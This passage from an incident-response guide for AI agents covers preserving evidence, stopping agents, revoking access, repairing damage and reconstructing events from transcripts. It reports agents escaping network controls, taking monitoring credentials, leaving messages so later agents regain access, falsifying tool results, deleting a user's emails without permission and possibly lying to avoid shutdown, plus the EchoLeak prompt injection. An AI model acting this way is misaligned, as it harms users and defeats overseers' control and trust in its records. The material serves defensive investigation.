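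| Provider's server logs | Model provider | From nothing to years, depending on the contract | What did the provider's servers receive and return? |

The best single item to save is usually the last complete request that the scaffold sent to the model. If the scaffold sends the whole conversation each time, that request contains the system prompt, tool descriptions, retrieved text, earlier tool results, the model's name and many of its settings. Saving it takes seconds and covers much of the first six rows. A screenshot of the chat is a poor substitute because it usually omits the instructions and tool descriptions. The responder also needs any reply to that request, since it may contain the harmful call.

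Sampling settings control how the model picks each word from the likely candidates. The main one, temperature, sets how random the choice is, and the seed is the starting number for the random choices. Without a record of these settings, investigators who rerun the agent may test a noticeably more or less erratic version of it.

Responders need to save the text of the documents the agent retrieved, as well as any links, because a linked page may change within the hour, perhaps because whoever planted an instruction there has removed it. Many deployers keep documents in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning and can return different ones after an update. Responders therefore need both the passages the agent received and a copy of the database.

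Pending tasks deserve a higher priority than their volatility alone would give them. A job scheduled for midnight may remain available as evidence for hours, but it can still do damage after the agent has stopped. For each credential, investigators need its identifier, its permissions, when it was issued and when the agent used it, but rarely the password or key itself. AI Investigations recommends listing every account and permission the agent held and checking the list against the services' own records, because operators routinely underestimate what they have granted.

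Responders can lose evidence while trying to protect it. Freezing a process preserves its memory, but the hosting platform may treat an unresponsive program as crashed and replace its container, so responders need to switch off automatic replacement first. Turning on more detailed logging can destroy evidence too if it requires a restart. AI Investigations advises against asking the agent to explain itself in the first hours, because the answer will contaminate both the record and the responders' memories of events. The question also adds text to the conversation and could set off compaction. Once investigators have a saved copy of the session, they can question that copy instead.

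### What only the model provider holds

A deployer that uses a hosted model can save nearly everything on its own side, including prompts, visible outputs, tool calls, scaffold code, memory and the container. The provider holds the full hidden reasoning, any instructions it added, the exact build of the model behind the public name, and its server logs. When the agent itself runs on the provider's platform, the provider holds even more of the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's paper on agent incidents gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which used its own browser instead of the user's, so OpenAI could obtain details of the browsing session that the user might not have.

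AI Investigations tells responders to send the provider a preservation request on the first day that names the account and time window and asks it to keep the records for longer. Saving conversation and request IDs makes this much easier. For example, users can include a conversation ID in feedback to OpenAI, and Ezell and colleagues note that the company can use it to find the matching logs.

A request like this only works if the provider still has the records. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs by default.

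OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken different approaches to retaining customer data. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Anthropic considers such records essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI is trying to address the same problem with Private Safety Processing, which assesses risks across interactions while remaining compatible with zero retention. A deployer shouldn't count on this system for evidence, since it is designed to work without keeping the customer's content.

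Zero retention is good for privacy, but it may leave the deployer with the only copy of the records. Customers may think they have asked OpenAI to store their conversations, but according to its developer documentation, its servers treat the storage setting as off under zero retention, even when the customer's request turns it on. Features that are not eligible for zero retention may still keep application state, the data a feature needs to continue from one request to the next, so a responder should know in advance which of these features the agent uses. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, so an employee who runs company work through a personal subscription leaves records under different rules.

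If a Codex CLI customer has opted out of storage, OpenAI keeps only the decryption key, so the encrypted block in the customer's session file may be the only copy of the model's full reasoning. OpenAI might later be able to decrypt that block, but not if a responder has deleted it to make the transcript easier to read.

Model versions can disappear as well. AI Investigations warns that providers update models silently, and that within weeks nobody may be able to establish which version was running. The log should record the most specific identifier the provider returns, because a product name that always points to the newest version does not show which one was used. Providers also retire old models, and a deployer with a perfect record of the inputs may then be unable to run them through the same model. In a serious case, the preservation request should ask how long the version will stay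 available and whether the provider can keep it for investigators.

Deployers that run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines avoid most of this dependence, because they can save the weights along with the software and settings used to run them.

### What to report and what to retain

Ezell and colleagues set out the most detailed requirements specific to agents, covering activity logs, system documentation, and tools. They separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep and give investigators on request, because much of the useful material is too sensitive to share widely.

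| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and scaffold component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation; settings such as temperature and seed where these are not sensitive | Training and evaluation details; a change log for each version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffold code |
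| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, instructions, access requirements, and the data the tool collects about users | Every attempted action and what came back; errors; how the agent got access; the tool's state before, during and after |

Logging every scaffold component is worth the trouble, though many deployers won't be used to it. If a filter removes half of an error message, the model's transcript contains only the half that got through, with no sign that anything is missing. The tool's state matters for a similar reason. If an agent bought the wrong items, investigators need to know what was already in the shopping cart when it started. Ezell and colleagues point out that if a browsing agent's log consists of page snapshots, it may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

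In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data, a flaw known as EchoLeak that Microsoft has since fixed. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's wishes or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would want the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. They would also want the change log for Copilot's defences to judge the fix.

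Guidance for responders covers much of the same material. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends logging twelve attributes, including the prompt, the output, the model's name and version, retrieved documents, tool calls, the identity behind each action, and an identifier that links events across systems. Elsewhere it also recommends capturing system prompts and the model's other parameters. It stresses keeping the raw output because the same input may not produce it again. The twelve attributes don't include the state of a tool before and after a call. They also omit the model's reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues consider useful for every type of cause in their framework.

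The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit software security project, is strongest on models that the deployer gets from someone else. It recommends recording the version identifier, the size and time of each request, any text that the deployer's software added to the prompt, and which system the request came from. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds plugin changes to the usual list of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, which is sensible because a plugin that updated itself shortly before an incident may have caused it.

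Both of the longer guides could mislead a responder who follows them from top to bottom. The Coalition for Secure AI says to make forensic copies before containment. Yet for systems with memory, its table of containment steps lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history before making the copies. OWASP's advice on supply-chain attacks (those that arrive through a compromised model or software package) lists removing the container as a containment step for models developed in-house, and puts forensic preservation under post-incident activity. Presumably neither organization intends anyone to delete the evidence first, but people under pressure tend to follow a checklist in order, so preservation should be listed before any step that erases something.

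Ezell and colleagues explain what an investigator will eventually want, but do not rank it for a responder who has only a few minutes. They acknowledge that their framework also depends on developers and deployers choosing to keep complete logs. The two approaches fit together fairly well, because a responder has far less to capture before shutdown if the deployer already records what Ezell and colleagues ask for.

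### Private data and secrets

Storing an agent's full transcript creates a new target for thieves, because the transcript can contain medical details, customers' addresses, private messages and working passwords. OWASP warns that storing users' prompts for analysis may raise privacy concerns. Ezell and colleagues accept that privacy law and confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from keeping some logs.

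One response is to mask sensitive data as the scaffold writes the log, which AWS's logging service has as a built-in feature. But masking can remove what an investigator needs. If an agent sent a payment to the wrong account and the log replaces every account number with asterisks, an investigator can't trace where the agent got the number. A better method is to replace each value with its own code, so that the same account always appears under the same code. The code should depend on a secret key that the deployer stores elsewhere. With an ordinary hash, a thief could hash every possible account number and look for matches, because there are few enough of them.

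The routine log needs only an identifier for each password or key. But if the context window contains a live key, masking it would alter the evidence, so the responder should save an encrypted original, make a masked copy for everyday work, and have the key replaced. If an AI model helps to analyse the original, it should run on the deployer's own machines, as Hugging Face's did in July.

Limits on who can see captured data and how long it is kept help protect privacy. Brezinski and Killalea say that evidence should be available only to people who would normally have access to the information in it, and that responders should not search personal files without sufficient indication of a real incident. NIST recommends setting rules in advance for examiners who accidentally find passwords or patients' records. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending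 it if an investigation is needed. They would keep logs for longer where agents make purchases, help with financial decisions or do other risky work.

Keeping complete transcripts for a short time seems a better compromise than keeping very little about every run. A deployer that stores them for 30 days, restricts who can open them, and deletes them unless someone places a hold will usually have what it needs when an incident comes to light quickly, but it will lose the evidence for incidents discovered later. A harmful note in an agent's memory may cause no damage for months, so the deployer should keep the history of memory and configuration changes for longer than it keeps customers' conversations.

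The scaffold can reduce the cost of recording every request by storing each addition to the conversation only once, since each request repeats the whole conversation so far. It can also store a hash of each complete request, to verify that the pieces reconstruct it correctly, and save a full copy just before each compaction. In a run of 200 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the full requests would total about 20 million tokens, but the final conversation is only 200,000 tokens long, so this method takes about a hundredth of the space.

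### Ten minutes with a support agent

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that answers customers and can issue refunds through a payment service. An alert shows it has refunded eleven orders in 15 minutes, several for customers who had not asked for refunds. The agent uses a hosted model under zero-retention terms. A scheduled update will replace the agent's container in ten minutes, and the only responder on duty isn't authorized to postpone it.

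The responder first blocks the agent's refunds at the payment service and pauses the process, which stops the loss without erasing anything. (The next section deals with ways of stopping an agent.) The rest of the ten minutes might go like this:

| Minute | What the responder saves | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The time of the alert, the block and the pause; the identifier of the payment credential | Whether a disputed refund came before or after the block, and whether this agent made it |
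| 1–3 | The session: the last complete request and everything after it, including encrypted reasoning | Whether a customer's message, a policy document or nothing in view called for the refunds |
| 3–4 | A snapshot of the container and its memory, which continues in the background | Whether the scaffold changed an order number or an amount on its way to the payment service |
| 4–5 | A list of queued refunds, scheduled jobs and running sub-agents | Whether a later refund was left over from this run or was a new incident |
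| 5–7 | The agent's saved notes and the refund policy as the agent retrieved it | Whether an earlier conversation left an instruction behind, or the policy itself was wrong that day |
| 7–8 | The tool's description and version; the model identifier and settings | Whether the tool had recently changed, and whether a later rerun is a fair test |
| 8–10 | Hashes, with copies in storage the agent cannot reach; preservation requests to both companies | Whether anyone altered the files afterwards, and anything that only the two companies' logs contain |

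Responders copy the session file before taking the snapshot, even though the snapshot should include it, because snapshots sometimes fail and copying one file is quick. Under zero-retention terms, there may be no other copy of the conversation. The request to the model provider is still worth sending, because the provider may hold account records or application state that those terms do not cover.

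The payment service's full log can wait, since such companies generally keep transaction records for a long time. The responder should still note the current status of the eleven orders before colleagues start reversing refunds. Interviews can wait until the container is safe, but not for days. AI Investigations recommends that each person involved separately write down what they remember before discussing it and, if possible, before reading what the agent wrote.

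A separate dump of the process's memory is probably not worth attempting if the snapshot works. If the snapshot fails and the responder has never made a memory dump, AI Investigations advises moving on rather than taking time to learn how.

With only the payment log, which a finance team would naturally check first, the shop could work out who received how much and probably recover most of the money. But it would not know whether to correct the policy page, repair the refund tool or filter customers' messages more strictly, so it would have to decide whether to switch the agent back on without knowing what to fix.

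## Stopping the agent, removing its access and repairing the damage

The shop's responder blocked refunds at the payment service and paused the agent before saving any evidence. A responder can also ask an agent to stop, cut its network connection or end its process. Whichever method the responder uses, work that the agent has started on other machines can continue without it.

| Method | How fast it works | Harm that can continue | Evidence that survives |
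|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to stop | Seconds, minutes or never | Anything, if the agent carries on | Nearly all, though the request adds text to the context window |
| Revoking credentials | Seconds at some services, an hour or more at others | Actions through other credentials; jobs already submitted | Nearly all at first, but the agent is still running and can change files |
| Cutting the network | Seconds, if the responder controls the connection | Damage to local files; jobs on outside services | Memory and local files, unless the scaffold exits |
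| Pausing the process | Seconds | Sub-agents, separate programs and outside jobs | Memory and local files |
| Ending the process | Seconds | The same as for pausing, and the platform may restart the agent | The disk and outside logs, but not memory |

### Asking the agent to stop

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was the operator in the OpenClaw email case. The agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks before it began deleting her emails without permission. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them.

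A message can easily fail to stop a run. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a message sent during a run normally reaches the model at the next "model boundary", when the scaffold calls the model again. If the agent is running a command that deletes 200 emails, the message may arrive after they are gone. Some settings hold messages until the run has ended, and only the "interrupt" setting aborts it. Without that setting, even a message that arrives in time only adds text to the model's input, and the model may not stop.

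Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" message is hard-coded into OpenClaw. The scaffold recognises a hard-coded command and ends the run itself, so stopping the agent doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Operators should find out which commands work this way before they need one.

AI Investigations (2026) suggests asking the agent once, on the record, to stop, while using a stronger method to stop it, because both compliance and refusal are evidence. The agent's claim that it has stopped proves little. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

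### Revoking credentials

Revoking an agent's access often takes time because many services accept an access token until it expires. Disabling the agent's account prevents it from getting new tokens but may leave the current one working. On Microsoft's systems, a token can take 60 or 90 minutes to expire, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026).

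Microsoft has a faster method, continuous access evaluation, in which the issuer tells a service to stop accepting a token. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers software accounts only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services. It also excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles automatically. Okta, which sells identity software, has a "kill switch" for agents that requires an administrator to disable three separate components by hand. Existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.

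Revoking an agent's access stops it within minutes only if the services involved check for revocation quickly. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, calls stopping an agent "a solved problem" that takes minutes, but it is safer to block the agent at the service that carries out the harmful action, as the shop did, and then disable its account.

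### What it costs to capture evidence first

Suppose the shop's agent is issuing 40 wrongful refunds a minute at $50 each. These figures are invented, and the rate is much higher than in the earlier example. The shop is losing $2,000 a minute, so each choice has a price:

| What the responder does | How long refunds continue | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Revokes the payment credential, then captures evidence | 20 seconds | About $667 |
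| Captures evidence with the agent live | 6 minutes | $12,000 |
| Disables the account, but the payment service learns of it late | 15 minutes | $30,000 |
| Disables the account, but a new token works until it expires | 60 minutes | $120,000 |

Capturing evidence first costs over $11,000 more than revoking first and gains the responder very little, because revoking a payment credential doesn't erase the agent's context window. Revoking first would still be better if the shop could later recover 90% of the refunds, since it would lose $67 instead of $1,200. The order matters much less when the agent causes harm slowly. An agent that issues one wrongful refund an hour costs the shop an average of $5 during a six-minute capture.

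Revoking a credential before pausing the agent can go wrong if the agent holds other credentials. It may respond to the error by trying another account, much as one of OpenAI's agents found another way out after network controls blocked it. The responder should therefore pause the process immediately after revoking the credential, or pause it first if nobody knows what else the agent can use. An agent that keeps running may also fill its context window with error messages and trigger compaction.

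Revoking the agent's access can also warn an intruder who is controlling it. The intruder will see the agent's requests fail and may delete evidence or switch to access that the responder hasn't found. It may then be better to find all of the intruder's access first and close it all at the same time. Three minutes of searching would cost the shop $6,000, so the delay is worthwhile only if the intruder could do more harm than that through access the responder would otherwise miss. If the payment service can accept refund requests but hold the money for review, the responder can stop the loss without alerting the intruder.

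Revoking a credential that the agent shares can also cut off the other people and systems that use it. If the agent uses the same payment key as the shop's checkout, revoking the key may stop legitimate sales. If the agent uses an employee's account, disabling the account locks the employee out too. Giving each agent its own credentials avoids this.

### Cutting the network, pausing and ending the process

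AI Investigations recommends cutting the agent's network access, then suspending the agent, and killing it only if the harm is continuing and nothing else will stop it. This order protects evidence well. But if the agent is deleting local files, cutting network access may not help, and the responder should suspend the agent immediately.

If the model runs on a provider's servers, cutting the network also separates the agent from its model, so it can't choose any more actions. A command already running on the local machine will continue. Some scaffolds exit after repeated connection errors and lose whatever they held only in memory. The cut also has to cover internal services that can reach the internet on the agent's behalf, as OpenAI's package server did.

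Pausing is usually the best method when the responder controls the machine. On Linux and macOS, a single command freezes the agent's process, but any separate program the agent has started, such as one deleting files, keeps running. Pausing the whole container or virtual machine stops everything inside it. Neither pause affects a job the agent has already handed to another company's server. If the agent runs on the provider's own platform, the deployer usually can't freeze it and has to rely on the provider's stop button and on revoking credentials.

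Ending the process loses the most evidence. AI Investigations advises taking a picture of the screen first, if possible, and recording the exact time and who made the decision. Ending the process abruptly can also leave work half done, such as a transfer that has left one account but not reached the other. *MI9* (2025), a proposed system for controlling agents while they run, prioritises correcting an agent's behaviour over terminating it, partly because a sudden shutdown may corrupt the agent's state or trigger unexpected recovery behaviour. That is reasonable for minor violations, but an agent that is sending out money should be stopped, and its half-finished work can be repaired later.

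Stopping some agents would seriously disrupt the work they do. For these, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests switching them to read-only tools and requiring approval for high-impact actions. A support agent restricted this way could still answer questions about delivery while staff handle refunds.

Responders may also need to stop agents that have not yet done anything wrong. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from a hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it stopped all related evaluations, isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models. The later review found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If AISI had stopped only the run that raised the alert, any others still in progress could have continued.

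### Finding what outlives the process

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes containment from neutralising the threat. A contained system may still exist, but it must lose the ability to operate freely before recovery begins. Neutralising an ordinary agent mostly means finding what it left behind.

An agent can leave behind material that later agents use to regain access, as happened at OpenAI. At AISI, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with directions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them, and AISI needed GitHub's help to remove the material. Kovrr argues that standard plans break down at this stage because most agent incidents have no intruder, so there is "no persistence to find". That may be true of an agent that misread an instruction and deleted the wrong folder, but it was not true at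 AISI or OpenAI.

The search should cover the whole period since the agent's first suspicious action, which may have happened well before the alert. At AISI the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. Responders can list everything the transcript shows the agent creating, then query each service for everything created with the agent's credentials in the same period. They need to explain any item that appears on only one list.

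The search starts with sub-agents and scheduled jobs because they can do more damage while it continues. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators may not be able to see every sub-agent. It recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and keys, regularly comparing it with what is running, and refusing access to anything unlisted. An overlooked sub-agent then can't do much. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes deriving sub-agents' credentials from their parent's, so that revoking one invalidates the rest. This would save a lot of searching, but a service will still accept a copied credential until the revocation reaches it, and credentials the agent found elsewhere would remain valid.

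**New accounts and keys** can last a long time. OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens valid for a year, so responders could not wait for them to expire. The agents also created load balancers, which direct internet traffic to servers, and these may have exposed some internal systems. A search limited to accounts and running programs would miss them. AI Investigations also lists webhooks, which are standing instructions for one service to contact another when something happens.

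Memory and documents are harder to clean because agents copy and summarise what they read. Suppose a false note in the shop agent's memory says that every complaint deserves a refund. The agent includes this rule in a weekly summary, and a second agent uses the summary to write a reply template. Deleting the note leaves the summary and template in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes repairing an item from repairing what was derived from it. To claim a broader recovery, responders have to identify the affected derived items, test whether they still have an influence and disclose what they could not inspect. If no log records which notes the agent read and when, it may be simpler to restore its entire memory to a point before the false note appeared, even though some useful notes will be lost.

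Code written by an agent may run long after the agent has stopped, and sometimes it runs before anyone has approved it. At Hugging Face, agents opened a draft code change that started an automated workflow, though nobody merged the change into the product. Agents also replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that another job had run it, but a later job could have. Responders should review the code the agent committed and compare stored packages and images with known good originals.

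*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers an attack that stays hidden in agents until triggered, warns that replacing the model may not end the incident because the cause could be in a plugin, a startup prompt or a memory database. A new model connected to the same poisoned memory may well repeat the damage.

### Undoing the damage

Revoking access does nothing about actions the agent has already taken. Kovrr recommends classifying each tool in advance by whether its actions can be undone. Many actions fall between the extremes, because nobody can reverse them but someone can make up for them. Responders can call these compensable. For the shop, the classification might look like this:

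| Action | Class | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a customer's address in the database | Reversible | Restore the old address, unless a parcel has already gone to the new one |
| Issuing a refund | Reversible for a limited time, then compensable | Cancel it while it is pending; afterwards, ask the customer to return the money |
| Emailing customers a wrong policy | Compensable | Send a correction and honour reasonable claims |
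| Exposing an access key | Compensable | Replace the key and check what anyone did with it |
| Sending one customer's medical details to another | Irreversible | Tell the person affected and ask the recipient to delete the message |

An action can move down this scale as time passes, so repairs with a deadline should come first. The shop should cancel pending refunds before it corrects addresses for parcels that won't leave until tomorrow. It should not have the agent undo its own work, even though the agent already has the tools and the list of orders, because whatever made it issue the refunds may also affect how it reverses them.

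An agent reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Recovering from damage like this often depends on backups, and an agent with broad permissions may be able to destroy those too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends keeping backup accounts out of ordinary agents' reach, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration. It also recommends preventing agents from expiring backups in bulk. An agent that can't delete a backup may still be able to change how long it is kept.

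The right backup is usually the last one made before the agent's first harmful action, because the newest may already contain the damage. Responders should restore it to a separate system and compare it with the live data, because copying it over the live database would erase evidence and every legitimate order since the backup. They can then copy the clean versions of only the records that the agent damaged into the live database.

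A restored database may open without errors and still contain wrong data. The shop should check the number of orders, the totals and the links between orders and customers, then compare refunds with the payment service's records. Spot checks can miss rare errors. A random sample of 300 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record if 1% are wrong, but only about a 26% chance if 0.1% are wrong. Where an independent record exists, comparing every entry is better than sampling.

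### Restarting without knowing the cause

An organisation may want to restart its agent before it knows why the agent failed. Microsoft accepts that an investigation can narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, and says the response should not wait for certainty. In its three-stage process, responders reduce active harm within the first hour, extend the protections to related cases over the next 24 hours, and fix the source later. An agent restarted before the cause is known will run without that final fix, so the safeguards have to work whatever the cause turns out to be.

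Reasonable conditions for a restart would be:

- Responders have saved the evidence, including the exact configuration that failed.
- They have replaced every credential the agent held or could read, and have confirmed that the old ones no longer work.
- They have finished searching for what the agent left behind and have listed what they could not inspect.
- A control outside the agent requires a person's approval for irreversible actions.
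- Limits on the number and value of actions keep the worst likely loss tolerable.
- Someone is watching the agent, has the authority to stop it, and has practised doing so.
- A named person has approved the restart and written down what would trigger another stop.

The shop can set a refund limit without knowing the cause of the problem. If it can tolerate a loss of $1,000 and needs up to two hours to notice a problem and stop the agent, it can allow $500 in refunds an hour, or ten refunds of $50. Without a limit, the agent would give away $240,000 in those two hours at the earlier rate. The payment service should enforce the limit, because an instruction in the agent's prompt could fail for the same reason as the original instructions.

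Returning the agent to an earlier version may help. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping versions so that operators can go back to known good behaviour. Going back makes most sense when the trouble began soon after a change. If the agent had run unchanged for months, the earlier version may contain the same fault, and something new in the agent's inputs may have triggered it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends restoring network and messaging access in steps, after replacing credentials, checking the access rules and running canary tests (small trials where a failure would do little harm). A successful trial isn't enough to show that access is safe. On 6 July, after OpenAI rebuilt its package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but an agent succeeded less than two days later.

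Microsoft therefore keeps watching after each stage of a repair. If the shop's fault had appeared in one of every 500 conversations, the shop would need about 1,500 clean conversations, or five days at 300 a day, to bring the chance of missing an unrepaired fault below 5%. It should count the refunds that the agent requests as well as those that staff approve, because a wrongful request shows that the fault is still there even if someone rejects it. The calculation assumes that the trigger keeps occurring at the same rate, so five days without a fault are weak evidence of a repair if the trigger was a monthly job or an attacker who has decided to wait.

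An agent should stay off if it worked around its controls or if responders can't establish what it can still reach. A spending limit offers little protection in those cases because the agent may get past that too. After its July incident, OpenAI did not automatically allow even its lower-risk hacking tests to resume. The shop's choice is easier because its staff can approve refunds by hand until it knows more.

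## Reconstructing events when records may be incomplete or false

After responders stop an agent and save its records, investigators have to work out what it did and in what order. The transcript is the obvious place to start because it lists the tool calls that the scaffold handled. But parts of a transcript can go missing, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents found ways to put false entries in theirs. Investigators therefore need to check transcripts against records that the agent could not change.

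### Joining the records

Investigators first convert all timestamps to one clock, using the clock differences that responders noted when they collected the evidence. They then match each tool call in the transcript to an entry in the log of the system that received it. This is easy if the scaffold attaches a unique ID to each request and the receiving system stores it. Otherwise, they have to match by account, action, content and time.

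Matching log entries to agents' calls by time alone is unreliable when many agents are running. Suppose 500 agents each make a call every ten seconds, and the investigators' times could be wrong by 12 seconds in either direction. About 1,200 calls could then match any one log entry.

The calls and entries that don't match are usually the most informative. For the online shop whose support agent issued wrongful refunds, the comparison could come out in four ways:

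| Transcript | Payment service's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| $50 refund | $50 refund | The records agree |
| $50 refund | $500 refund | The scaffold or the tool changed the amount, or someone altered the transcript |
| $50 refund | Nothing | The request failed and the tool wrongly reported success, or the transcript is false |
| Nothing | $50 refund | Another agent or a person used the same credential, or part of the transcript is missing or false |

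If the records disagree about whether a refund went through, investigators should rely on the payment service's log, because the service handled the money and the agent could not edit the log. The transcript contains only what the scaffold sent and received. It is still the better evidence of why the agent asked for the refund, since the payment service has no record of the conversation.

An outside log is trustworthy only if the agent could not write to it. Agents had obtained the credentials of OpenAI's monitoring tool, so investigators would need to check that tool's records before relying on them.

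The end of the break-in at Hugging Face shows why both kinds of record are useful. On 13 July, the agents' transcripts began to fill with rejected credentials and error messages. One agent apparently reasoned that a service was down for maintenance or overloaded. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face had locked the agents out and had contacted Modal, a cloud company, about a customer's sandbox that the agents had taken over. The transcripts confirm when the agents lost access, but an investigator with only the transcripts might have accepted the agent's mistaken explanation.

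Sometimes the available records don't show why something happened. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together, but they don't know what the process was. An investigator would naturally look at the records of whatever system started and stopped the runs.

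### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their study of the July incident is the most detailed public example of forensic work on agents' transcripts. They visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August, for six days in total, and focused on 7 to 13 July.

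The two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full chains of thought. Most of the board's entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. Once reassembled, the entries came to over 70,000 messages and files.

Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied for free.

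Processing speed mattered as well as money. OpenAI initially let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. If the average transcript had five million tokens, one pass through the whole set would take nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. The investigators ran twelve passes, searching for a different kind of behaviour in each. The higher limit made it practical to revise a question and run it again.

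The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To estimate these, the investigators found places where an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then spaced the actions in between evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with nine steps between, the fifth step would get an estimated time of 10:05.

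The method was tested by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, and a time is easy to estimate when another known time is nearby.

OpenAI also supplied the correct times of 20 actions. The investigators had already found times for ten of these in the transcript, and those times were right to within a few seconds. Their estimates for the other ten were right to within a few minutes. This accuracy is reassuring about typical actions but provides little evidence about rare, large errors. If 5% of the estimates were badly wrong, a check of ten would miss all the bad estimates about 60% of the time.

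An error of a few minutes can affect who appears to have done something first, even if it hardly matters for a break-in that lasted days. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result shortly before another agent announced a working method for doing so to the others, so they may have discovered it independently. But Wijk and colleagues caution that the reconstructed times could be wrong.

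### Widening the sample

The investigators eventually had 1,300 transcripts, but on their first visit OpenAI gave them about 80, then about 200 more, for a total of roughly 285. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the security flaws the agents had used.

A keyword search like this is a sensible start, but it mainly finds what investigators already know to look for. If an agent did something unexpected, it may have used none of the keywords.

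On the second visit, the investigators measured how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. They drew 100 random messages from the board and found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, but they found the writers of only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of those to the transcripts and estimated that the true share was roughly 30%, because its search had missed some matches.

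For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and selected all 1,196 transcripts from the hacking test between 7 and 13 July that contained the name of the message board's location. This rule doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which actions were important, but it leaves out agents that never used the board.

The larger set of transcripts changed the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually the name of an agent that handed out hundreds of assignments. They also discovered that agents had successfully falsified tool results, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had relied on only the first 285 transcripts, they would have treated those results as genuine.

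### How much was still missing

The investigators then repeated their test on the full set. They drew 100 random messages posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. Wijk and colleagues give these results in an appendix:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
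| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that part of the run | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. The text counts six messages with a known agent but no known action, and the table counts seven, so the table probably counts one message twice. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

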